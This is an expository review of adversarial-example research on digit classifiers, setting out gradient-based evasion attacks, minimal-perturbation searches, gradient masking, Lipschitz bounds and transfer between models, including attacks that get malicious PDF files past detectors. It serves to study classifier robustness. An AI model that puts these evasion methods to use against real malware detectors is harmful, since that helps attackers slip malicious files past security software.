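In a longer version of the paper, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) ran the opponent on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits. They compared an ordinary SVM, a faster implementation of the robust SVM of 2006, and two training methods of their own that cap the weights. Both of their methods had lower average error than the other two classifiers, and did so again on digits from the US Postal Service. On two smaller datasets, one of tumour measurements with 10 features and one of emails with 57, their methods did no better than the 2006 one when features went missing. They attributed the difference to redundancy in the digit images. Neighbouring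 pixels carry much the same information, so a classifier can spread its weight over them without losing accuracy, which is harder to do with ten tumour measurements.

The MNIST result depends on how Dekel and colleagues counted deletions. They gave each pixel a weight, which was high if that pixel alone was a good guide to the digit and low otherwise, and limited the total weight the opponent could delete. A corner pixel, which is blank in every image, had a weight near zero, while a pixel in the middle could use up a good part of the limit. They chose these weights because, when every pixel counted the same, the opponent could "completely devastate" all the classifiers, including their own dense ones, even with a small limit.

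They mention this in a paragraph on method and give no error rates, but it is the closest this work comes to directly testing a digit classifier against a chosen change. They justify treating some pixels as harder to delete than others by arguing that a designer could put more reliable sensors behind the important pixels. This makes sense for hardware faults. But in an image file, a pixel in the middle is no harder to erase than one in the corner, so the relevant result for that kind of attack is the one that treats all pixels as equally hard to delete. Linear digit classifiers with dense weights were safer than those with sparse weights, but they were still vulnerable.

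### Only linear models

Every classifier in these deletion games on digits computed a single weighted sum of the pixels, and none of the experiments included a neural network. With a weighted sum, sorting the pixels by their contributions finds exactly which K deletions do the most damage, which shows whether an image would still be classified correctly after any deletion of K pixels. Globerson and Roweis left extending the method to SVMs with curved boundaries as an open problem, because deleting a pixel changes the function that compares two images. In their later chapter, they added that training would typically no longer be convex.

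In a network with hidden layers, deleting one pixel can change how much another one matters, so ranking pixels by their separate effects may miss the most damaging combination. If a network survives that attack, this doesn't guarantee that it will survive others. Levine and Feizi (2019) later obtained a guarantee that doesn't require a linear model. Their method classifies many copies of an image, each with a random set of pixels removed, and takes the most common answer. An altered pixel can affect only the copies in which it remains. On MNIST, they could guarantee the answer for more than half of the images against any change to at most 8 pixels, whether the attacker erases ink or adds it.

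## Turning a 3 into a 7 by following the gradient, 2013

Sorting the pixels finds the most damaging change only for a linear model, but a program can also compute how the output of a network with hidden layers changes with each pixel, which is the gradient. In *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack linear models, SVMs with curved boundaries and neural networks. They illustrated the method on a handwritten 3, then measured its success against software that detects malicious PDF files.

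Their idea of moving an input along the gradient came from medical imaging. Golland, in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, had trained an SVM to distinguish schizophrenia patients from healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus, a brain structure. Doctors couldn't learn from the SVM's answers how the shapes differed, so Golland computed the "discriminative direction", the change that moves a shape towards the other group while altering as little else as possible. For linear SVMs and those with an RBF kernel, which measures closeness to stored examples, this direction is the gradient of the score.

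The other source was computer security, where classifiers face people who profit from fooling them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, let a simulated spammer add as many as 20 words to each message, and all 481 spam messages in one collection passed a filter that had missed only 94 of them before. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that a spammer who sees only how a linear filter classifies test messages can get spam past it with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding 30 words chosen with such tests, or at most 150 words chosen without them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, count the attacks of 2004 and 2005 as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters,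 although who discovered adversarial examples is still disputed.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Biggio and colleagues first stated their assumptions about the attacker. Their classifiers give each input x a score g(x) and label it malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. In the digit example, 3 is the malicious class and 7 the legitimate one.

The attacker wants a malicious input to be accepted. A score just below zero would be enough, but the designer could then catch the input by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker seeks the lowest score possible within the allowed amount of change, so that the classifier is wrong with high confidence. This differs from finding the smallest change that causes an error.

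Knowledge can include the training data, the features the classifier uses, the type of classifier, its trained weights, and its answers to inputs the attacker submits. The experiments covered two cases:

- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained model and can compute g and its gradient exactly.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the weights or the training data. The attacker collects similar examples, asks the target classifier to label them, trains a substitute on those labels, and attacks the substitute.

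Biggio and Roli later pointed out that even an attacker who supposedly knows nothing about an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a good idea, from its purpose, of what the training images looked like.

Capability covers what the attacker may alter. The attacker can't change the training data, and each altered input must stay within a distance d_max of the original. This limit represents the attacker's effort. For example, a spammer can change only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement. The definition doesn't require the change to be invisible, and the digit demonstration wasn't designed to make it so.

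### The search

The attack on an original image x⁰ is then an optimisation problem:

minimise g(x) over all images x with d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

For a curved score, no simple formula gives the answer, so the algorithm approaches it in small steps:

1. Start at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of g at the current image and rescale it to length 1.
3. Move the image a fixed distance against the gradient, which lowers the score.
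4. If the image is now further than d_max from the original, project it back to the edge of the permitted region.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a step no longer lowers the score appreciably.

This scheme is now called projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires only a gradient, which Biggio and colleagues wrote out for each type of classifier. For a linear SVM, the entry for pixel i is its weight wᵢ, whatever the image. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, each support vector contributes a term that fades with distance, so a descending image moves away from nearby stored 3s and towards nearby stored 7s. For a network with one hidden layer and sigmoid units, the entry is

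∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) × Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ,

where δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. In this case g is itself the output of a sigmoid and lies between 0 and 1.

The factor g(1 − g) equals 0.25 at the boundary, where g is 0.5. If the weighted sum entering the last sigmoid is 10, g is about 0.99995 and the factor is about 0.00005, so the gradient is thousands of times smaller than at the boundary, other things being equal. The factors δₖ(1 − δₖ) also shrink when hidden units are close to 0 or 1.

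### A pull towards real 7s

Lowering the score for "3" doesn't necessarily bring an image closer to any 7. As the inversion experiments had shown, training hardly constrains a classifier in regions without training images. Gradient descent can move an image into such a region and leave it stuck there while its score is still positive. If the attacker has only a substitute model, the substitute's score in that region may also be a poor predictor of the target's.

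Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate examples. The attack now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where x₁ to xₙ are examples that the classifier assigns to the legitimate class, here 7. Each exponential is 1 if the image coincides with the example and falls towards 0 with distance. The sum is a kernel density estimate, a measure of how many of these examples lie nearby. The constant h sets how quickly their influence fades, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. With λ = 0, the attack follows the score alone.

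They called the addition the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. In a two-dimensional illustration, when the classifier drew a closed boundary around the legitimate class, gradient descent without the added term took many malicious points past that class into empty space, and they never crossed the boundary. With the term, the points turned towards the legitimate examples and crossed the boundary. However, this route is less direct, so it may need more changes to reach the same score.

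### One 3 and two attacks

For the digit demonstration, Biggio and colleagues used a single pair of MNIST digits, as the 2006 deletion experiments had. They trained a linear SVM on 100 randomly chosen images and attacked a 3 that it classified correctly. The attacker had perfect knowledge of the model and, unlike the 2006 attacker, could add ink as well as remove it and could change a pixel partially.

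The attack could change an image by an L1 distance of at most 5,000 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale, or 19.6 when pixels run from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn almost 20 blank pixels fully black, or to change all 784 pixels by about 6 grey levels each. Each step used 10 grey levels, so the attack could run for 500 steps before reaching the limit.

Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7. Even after 500 steps, the image only weakly resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, but the attack still fooled the SVM, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

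The first result also limits what the gradient can explain about a classifier. Golland had used it to show how two groups of shapes differ. On this 3, following the gradient changed the answer without producing much that a person would recognise as a 7. The direction shows what the SVM responds to, which need not be what distinguishes the digits for a reader. (Golland studied very small movements of examples near the boundary, so the digit result doesn't contradict the medical one.)

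The paper demonstrates the attack on a single 3 and gives no error rate for digits under attack, so it doesn't show how many other 3s would be misclassified or how small a change would usually be enough. The SVM was trained on only 100 images, which made it much weaker than the best digit classifiers of the time. The paper describes the SVM as linear, but Biggio's 2022 lecture slides, *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, show the same example with an RBF kernel, so its type is uncertain. If it was linear, the paper's only evidence about nonlinear models comes from the PDF test.

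### Neural networks that seemed harder to fool

PDF files can carry embedded programs, which makes them a popular way to spread malicious software. The detectors in this test counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object might break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The limit on added keywords ranged from 0 to 50.

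Biggio and colleagues randomly split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into equal training and test sets, and averaged the results over five such splits. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed as the budget grew.

| Detector | Attack on the score alone | Attack with the mimicry term |
|---|---|---|
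| Linear SVM | Almost always evaded with 5 to 10 added keywords | Less successful for the same number of keywords |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Harder to evade than the linear SVM | Significantly more successful in the setting tested |
| Network with one hidden layer | Most attacks stopped after a few steps | Much more successful |

Against the linear SVM, the attack raised the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached the cap of 100, then moved on to the next. In most cases the first keyword was "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files. When the attack targeted only the classifier's score, an attacker who had trained a substitute classifier on just 100 files evaded the detectors almost as often as one with perfect knowledge.

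The neural networks were small, with 5 or 20 hidden units, and at first they seemed much more robust than either SVM. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the score, where its gradient is close to zero. Step 5 of the algorithm ends the search when the score stops falling appreciably, which can happen almost immediately in a flat region. The small gradient doesn't shorten each move, because the algorithm rescales it.

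The mimicry term gave the search a direction that didn't depend on the network's score. It moved the malicious file towards legitimate ones even where the score was flat, and once the file left that flat region, the score began to fall as well. Biggio and colleagues tested this on the network with 5 hidden units, and evasion rose sharply whether the attacker had perfect or limited knowledge.

Biggio and colleagues suggested drawing a detector's boundary more tightly around the legitimate class, so that an attacker would have to imitate that class closely. Close imitation may be impossible for a malicious PDF, which must still contain a working attack. They also proposed adding the altered examples to the training set. They expected either measure to make the detector flag more harmless files by mistake.

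### Why a failed attack proves little

The mimicry term changed how the attack searched, but not the budget or the network. The altered files that evaded the network had therefore been within the attacker's reach all along, and the first attack had missed them. A failed attack shows only that a particular search found nothing, unless there is also a proof that no successful change exists, like the one that sorting gave for linear models.

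Biggio and Roli say that attacks with perfect knowledge give an upper bound on how much a classifier's performance can degrade. The PDF test shows that this holds only if the search finds the most damaging change. With perfect knowledge but no mimicry term, the search did much less damage to the networks than was possible.

Density estimation is one way for an attacker to escape a flat region. In the 2022 lecture, Biggio recommends a simpler method from later work, which starts the search from an example already in the target class. A third way is to follow the gradient of a different quantity, as in a recent case.

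*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One classifier was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained on clear examples of filled and empty bubbles. An attack using the usual softmax loss left its accuracy at 100%, however much each pixel was allowed to change. That can't be real robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel over its full range can replace an empty bubble with a filled one. A second attack used the difference between the two class scores before softmax and reduced the accuracy to 0%. When each pixel could change by at most a quarter of its full range, accuracy was 100% under the first attack and 50% under the second.

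Rounding caused the zero gradients. For one image, the network's scores were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that the computer rounded the softmax probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The error in each class was then zero, and so was every entry of the input gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot* presents this as the first observation of the problem in classifiers without any defence. The PDF networks of 2013 had no defence either, but their gradients were only close to zero.

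Researchers now call this gradient masking, and it has also produced misleading results in tests of models designed to resist attack. A large budget can expose it. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one defence based on image compression withstood a 400-step PGD attack at a budget that defeated all the other defences, which suggested that its gradient was masked.

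## The smallest change that makes a digit network fail, 2013

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong answer, whereas Biggio and colleagues limited how far an attacker could move an image and looked for the lowest score within that limit. In a paper posted in December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the average size of this smallest change for six models trained on MNIST. In 2024, the machine learning conference ICLR named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

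### The radius around a training image

Networks with many layers can classify an image correctly even when no training image is close to it pixel by pixel, for example when an object appears from a new angle. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that arguments for this ability took for granted that every training image x has a small safe radius ε > 0 around it:

if ‖r‖ < ε, then x + r gets a high probability of the correct class.

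Many kernel methods, the family that includes SVMs with curved boundaries, rest on smoothness of this kind.

Read literally, the assumption is almost impossible to violate. A digit network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if it gives the correct digit a clearly higher score than the others, its answer must stay the same within some radius of the image, however tiny. The important question is whether that radius covers every change too faint to matter to someone reading the digit. If the network misclassifies a changed image, the radius is smaller than the distance between that image and the original.

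### Looking for the nearest wrong answer

Let f(x) be the class that the model assigns to the image x, and let l be some other class. The problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

The limit on the pixels, known as a box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the class is harder to handle. The class jumps from one digit to another at the boundary and is constant everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

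minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with the same limit on the pixels.

The loss is low when the model gives class l a high probability, and c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If c is very small, the model will classify the image as l, but the image may change more than necessary. The smallest change is found at the value of c where the classification switches to l, so the program has to solve the problem repeatedly with different values of c, a procedure called a line search.

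(The paper asks for the minimum c that works. In this formula a higher price gives a smaller change, so the search should want the largest.) Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put the constant on the loss instead, so that the lowest workable value is the right one. Their version runs as follows:

1. Start with a tiny constant C.
2. Find the r that minimises ‖r‖ + C × loss.
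3. If the model does not answer l, double C and return to step 2.
4. Once the model answers l, try the value halfway between the highest C known to fail and the lowest known to succeed.
5. Repeat step 4 until the two values almost meet, and keep the last successful r.

For step 2, both groups used L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates the function's curvature from the gradients at its last few steps. This lets it step in better directions than plain gradient descent. It suits the task because an MNIST image has only 784 pixels to adjust, far fewer than the number of weights in most networks.

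Szegedy and colleagues noted that the penalty method would find the smallest change that causes an error if the loss were convex. The loss of a network with hidden layers is not convex, so the search can settle on a larger change than necessary. Each distance they report is therefore an upper bound on the smallest one.

### Six digit models

Three of the models were softmax regressions that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that keeps them small. Two were sigmoid networks with two hidden layers. The last had one layer of 400 units, which the team trained as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, before adding a softmax classifier on top. The table lists the average root-mean-square distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%, and the equivalent L2 distance, which is 28 times that figure.

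| Model | Test error | Average distortion | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Softmax regression, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Softmax regression, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, 100 and 100 hidden units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, 200 and 200 hidden units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
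| Autoencoder layer with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Turning two or three blank pixels fully black gives an L2 distance of about 1.6, although the search spread its changes over more pixels. Many of the altered digits also fooled models other than the one they were made for, so the failures did not depend on a single set of weights.

Hidden layers cut the test error from 7.4% to 1.64% but did not increase the distance an image had to move before the network failed. A classifier that computes a single weighted sum per class fails at almost the same distance as the smaller sigmoid network, although the paper presents its result as one about deep networks. The model that was hardest to fool also had the highest test error.

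Heavy weight decay must have achieved this by changing the pattern of the weights, not just their size, probably by spreading them over more pixels, as in the dense classifiers of Dekel and colleagues. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their scores divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their weights. Halving every weight halves both numbers (ignoring the bias), so the distance stays the same.

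The paper gives no rule for choosing the wrong label l, though the choice affects the size of the change needed. Carlini and Wagner found that, on a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy, the average L2 distance was 1.36 for the easiest wrong digit, 1.76 for one chosen at random and 2.60 for the hardest.

None of the six models was convolutional. Szegedy and colleagues said they had no convolutional results for MNIST yet, but suggested that convolution would not help, based on first experiments with AlexNet, a convolutional network for photographs. Gu and Rigazio reported MNIST results for a convolutional network in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their network misread 0.90% of unaltered test digits, and the attack fooled it on every digit at an average distortion of 0.095. In *Persistent Classification* (2024), Bell, Glickenstein and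 colleagues rebuilt part of the 2013 table and added nine convolutional networks of different widths, using 300 altered digits for each model.

| Model | Szegedy and colleagues | Gu and Rigazio | Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, light to heavy decay | 0.062 to 0.14 | not tested | 0.123 to 0.278 |
| 100 and 100 hidden units | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 200 and 200 hidden units | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
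| Autoencoder layer with softmax | 0.086 | 0.098 | not tested |
| Convolutional networks | not tested | 0.095 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The repeat experiments confirm that the attack works and that heavier weight decay increases the distance, but their distances are up to twice as large. Some of this difference comes from the methods. The hidden layers in the repeat experiments used rectified units, which output zero for negative sums, instead of sigmoids, and Gu and Rigazio saved time by using one value of c for all images instead of searching for a separate value for each. Their printed formula for distortion lacks the square root, but their figures agree with those of Bell and colleagues only if they took it. Convolutional networks needed slightly larger changes than the non-convolutional networks with two hidden layers, but were still far from safe.

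*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that L-BFGS did not always find the smallest change. The paper's own method, also called DeepFool, treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats. On a network without convolution, the changes were 0.12 times the length of the image vector with L-BFGS and 0.11 times with DeepFool. On a version of LeNet, they were 0.25 and 0.20 times. L-BFGS also took more than two seconds per digit on the first network and more than four on the second, while DeepFool took about a tenth of a second or less.

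Carlini and Wagner later found smaller changes than DeepFool, with an average L2 distance of 1.36 on their own network, compared with DeepFool's 2.11. They also compared seven objectives for the penalty method and found that cross-entropy, the usual loss with softmax, gave changes about a quarter larger than the best objective. The smallest changes for the 2013 networks could therefore be well below the published figures. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes using Reluplex, a tool that proves properties of networks, to find changes that are provably the smallest in the L1 or L-infinity norm for some MNIST networks.

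### The same digits with random noise

Szegedy and colleagues compared the chosen changes with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an L2 length of about 2.8, well above the 1.6 and 1.8 that made the two sigmoid networks misclassify every training digit, yet it caused no errors in either network. When the standard deviation was 0.3, an L2 length of about 8.4, their error rates were 5% and 4.3%.

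The team also showed a sample of digits with noise of 1.0. A person can hardly read them, yet the classifier still got 51% right. (One set of lecture notes, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, gives this accuracy for noise of 0.1, which would make the network look far more fragile than it was.)

Much of the difference comes from the number of pixels. Suppose the boundary near a digit is flat and 1.6 away. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel, it also has a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction. Crossing would take a deviation 16 times that size, which in practice never happens. If the standard deviation is 1.0 instead, crossing takes a deviation of only 1.6 times that size, which happens about once in 18 tries. Each digit also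 has nine wrong classes around it, and some digits are closer to a boundary than average, so errors should be frequent at this noise level.

Bell and colleagues measured each image's noise tolerance as the strongest noise at which the network still gave at least 70% of the noisy copies the same class as the image itself. For the networks with 100 and 200 units per layer, the average tolerance for real digits was 0.65 and 0.73, about eight times the distortion of the chosen changes that fooled the same networks.

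### A guarantee from the layers

Szegedy and colleagues also used the weights to bound how far a small change to the input can move a network's output. Suppose that moving the input of layer k by some distance never moves its output by more than Lₖ times that distance:

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖ for all x and r,

where φₖ is the function that the layer computes. Lₖ is an upper Lipschitz constant for the layer. Since each layer's output is the next one's input, the factors multiply, and the whole network has the constant L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

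For a layer that computes max(0, Wx + b), the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, and replacing negative values with zero never moves two outputs farther apart. Lₖ is therefore at most the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, never increases distances either. For convolutional layers, the team calculated the stretching factor from the Fourier transforms of the filters.

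A small L rules out adversarial examples within a known radius. The earlier image of a 3 has a score of 5 for "3" and 3 for "8". A change of length ‖r‖ moves the list of ten scores by at most L‖r‖, which can narrow the gap between two of them by at most √2 × L‖r‖. The gap here is 2, so the answer cannot change if ‖r‖ is below 2/(√2 × L). If L is 1, no change with an L2 length below 1.4 can alter the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

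The paper gives these bounds only for AlexNet, which is not a digit network. They are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the rest. Their product is about 790,000. With that product as L, the same gap of 2 would guarantee an unchanged answer only for changes shorter than 0.000002.

This bound is useless as a guarantee, but Szegedy and colleagues stressed that it is not evidence that a harmful change exists. Multiplying the factors assumes that the direction one layer stretches most always comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most, and that no unit outputs zero. The product can therefore be far larger than the stretch near real images. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a product of about 2,510 for the five convolutional layers of a pretrained AlexNet, while the steepest local stretch at any of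 500 photographs was 1.44.

Another objection in the 2014 lecture notes is that a Lipschitz constant describes the whole space of images, so one steep place among images of static would raise it for every digit. Tighter bounds are hard to compute, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the product of the layer bounds as its simplest upper bound. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising the layer bounds during training. This makes sense even if a large bound proves nothing, because pushing it down far enough would produce a useful guarantee.

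### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered a conjecture to explain how a network could read more than 98% of new digits correctly when practically every digit had a misread image close to it. They proposed that adversarial images form "pockets" that have an extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but are dense, so there is one near virtually every test image. They compared these images to the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two numbers on a line, yet a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being one. They added that they did not deeply understand how often such images occur.

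The comparison with fractions cannot be exact, because fractions come arbitrarily close to every number, while the Lipschitz argument implies a small zone without errors around each digit that the network classifies correctly by some gap. The comparison could still hold loosely if the pockets of errors are a short distance away and take up so little space that random sampling misses them. The noise results fit this explanation, but they fit a flat boundary equally well. The network would misclassify everything beyond a flat boundary, yet weak noise would still almost never reach that region from 1.6 away.

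A better test starts from the altered image and checks whether noise restores the right answer. Gu and Rigazio expected that it would, because they first assumed that the blind spots were small. But blurring every image with a filter 5 pixels wide corrected only about half of the altered digits for their convolutional network, and they concluded that the blind spots were relatively large. Tabacof and Valle added noise to 125 altered digits, 100 times each, for a linear classifier and for a convolutional network. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original alteration to move all of the digits out of the wrong class. Classification was even more stable in the regions around the original digits.

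Bell and colleagues' results depend on the model. In their convolutional networks, average noise of only 0.03 to 0.10 was enough to bring the share of altered digits' copies that kept the wrong label below 70%. This could mean that the altered digits lie in thin pockets, but an image that has only just crossed a flat boundary would also lose its new label easily. In their softmax regression with light weight decay, the same drop took noise of 1.68, more than for the real digits. Those altered images must have gone well past the boundary, which would also explain part of the difference between their distances and those of 2013.

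The conjecture that adversarial examples lie in small pockets doesn't fit the linear models well, and the evidence on convolutional networks is ambiguous. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, soon rejected the conjecture and attributed adversarial examples to the models' linearity.

### How visible the changes are

Szegedy and colleagues called the perturbations "imperceptible" in the abstract they posted online, but "hardly perceptible" in the final version of the paper. They claimed that for every network, including those trained on MNIST, the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The most striking examples are photographs, which AlexNet classified as ostriches after changes with an average distortion of 0.0065.

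For the smaller sigmoid network on MNIST, the distortion was 0.058, about nine times the 0.0065 for AlexNet on photographs. On a scale from 0 to 255, that is a typical change of 15 grey levels per pixel, compared with fewer than 2 in the photographs. The total L2 distance is larger for the photographs, at about 2.6 for AlexNet's usual input size of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, compared with 1.6 for the digits. But that change is spread over nearly 200 times as many values, so each one changes much less.

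Later comparisons also found larger changes in altered digits than in altered photographs. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, measured an average distortion of 0.089 on 900 altered digits and 0.0107 on 112 altered photographs, and had to magnify the changes to the photographs 100 times to make them visible in print. Tabacof and Valle described the changes to digits as "larger and more visible" than those to photographs, and as looking faintly like erasing and rewriting. Smudges are also easier to see on a digit's blank background, which has no texture to hide them.

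Viewers disagree about how noticeable such changes are. Carlini and Wagner made changes of a similar size and judged almost all of their altered digits visually indistinguishable from the originals. The main exception was a 7 that the network classified as a 6. Szegedy and colleagues ran no test with human viewers, but their printed examples, at distortions of 0.06 and 0.063, are still easy to read, so the network's answers count as mistakes even where the changes are visible. The evidence is weaker for the heavily regularised softmax regression, because its average distortion of 0.14 amounts to 36 grey levels per pixel.

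## Altered digits that also fool other networks

If an altered digit fools only the network it was made for, the error might be an accident of training, such as the random weights the network started with. If it often fools a separately trained network too, the cause must be something the two networks share, such as the training data, the type of model or the shapes of the digits. Researchers call this effect "transfer". It also matters for security, because an attacker who can't inspect a classifier can develop the attack on a substitute model, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors.

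### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images in half and trained three sigmoid networks, A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Each network misclassified about 2% of the test digits.

For each network, the team then searched for the smallest change to each test digit that made the network misread it, and gave the altered digits to the other two networks. In a second round, they kept the direction of each change but enlarged it to a root-mean-square distortion of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8.

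| Altered for | Tested on | What differs | Error at the smallest change (about 0.06) | Error when enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | architecture | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | architecture | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | training half | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | training half | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | both | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | both | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of equal size | all three | | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

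The smallest changes transferred weakly to other networks. Network C misread 5.9% of the digits altered for A, but it would have misread about 2% of them unaltered. The one high rate was 26.2%, for network B on digits altered for A, while A misread only 6.25% of the digits altered for B. With only one network of each kind, it is hard to know how much of that difference is chance.

Enlarging the changes by about two-thirds (the paper gives 40%) caused many more errors. Networks trained on the same images misclassified nearly all of the digits altered to fool one another, despite their different architectures. Networks trained on different halves of the images misclassified 22% to 50%. Noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits, so shared training images explain much of the transfer but not all of it.

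Larger changes also fooled other networks more often among the six models the team trained on the full training set. Softmax regressions with heavier weight decay needed larger changes, and digits altered for the versions with light, medium and heavy decay fooled the smaller sigmoid network 2%, 36% and 48% of the time. Weight decay also changes the pattern of the weights, so the size of the changes may not be the only reason. Changes computed for a model with just one weighted sum per class could often mislead a network with hidden layers.

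### Boundaries that lie close together

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different MNIST models. They moved each test digit along one network's input gradient and recorded where that network and a second one changed their answers. On average, the first network's boundary was an L2 distance of 1.64 from the original digit, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. An image altered just enough to fool the first network may not fool the second, but moving it about 0.32 further is typically enough.

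The 2013 search looked for the direction in which one network's boundary was closest. Another network's boundary will usually be further away in that direction, so the changes were more likely to fall short of it. The networks trained on different halves of the training data also seem to have been less alike than the pair measured in 2017. The enlarged changes went about 1.1 beyond A's boundary, but C still classified 57% of the digits correctly.

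Using changes with an L2 length of up to 5, Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 mutually perpendicular directions per digit in which a change fooled one fully connected network. About 25 of these also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first, and only about 2 of these also fooled the second.

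Regions this broad are more likely than small pockets to overlap between models. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found similarly broad regions in networks that classify colour photographs. The boundary remained close to the 100 test images in subspaces of up to 50 dimensions.

### The same wrong answer

To see how often different models give the same wrong answer for an altered digit, Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a softmax regression and a shallow RBF network. Of the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax regression gave the same wrong answer for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%. Much of that difference arises because the RBF network misclassified fewer of them. Among digits that both models in a pair misclassified, the softmax regression matched the maxout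 network's answer 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that the softmax regression misclassified about 65% of the digits that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network about 29%.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained with the methods of the time all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, because those weights capture what the samples have in common. If the models' weights are similar, a change that pushes one model's scores towards "8" will push the others' scores the same way.

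The agreement figures support this only in part. Two models that chose at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, which is too low a baseline because some digits look alike and even unrelated models should often make the same mistake. The paper gives no better baseline, but the RBF network's results can serve as a rough one. That network matched the softmax regression 53.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as it matched the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model, but it could equally mean that any model confuses certain pairs of digits.

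Among these numbers, the best evidence for similar weights is therefore the 30-point gap between 84.6% and 54.3%, but those two results come from different sets of digits. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

### Is it the weights or the data?

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested the idea more directly in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They trained five softmax regressions on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images, then altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε, here 0.3, in a single step. For every pair of softmax regressions, more than 94% of the digits altered to fool one also fooled the other. For convolutional networks trained on the same five sets, the rate was at least 49%. This would be expected if linear classifiers learn nearly the same weights from different images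 and deeper networks only partly resemble linear classifiers. But these changes are large, with an L2 distance of up to 8.4, three times that of the enlarged digits of 2013.

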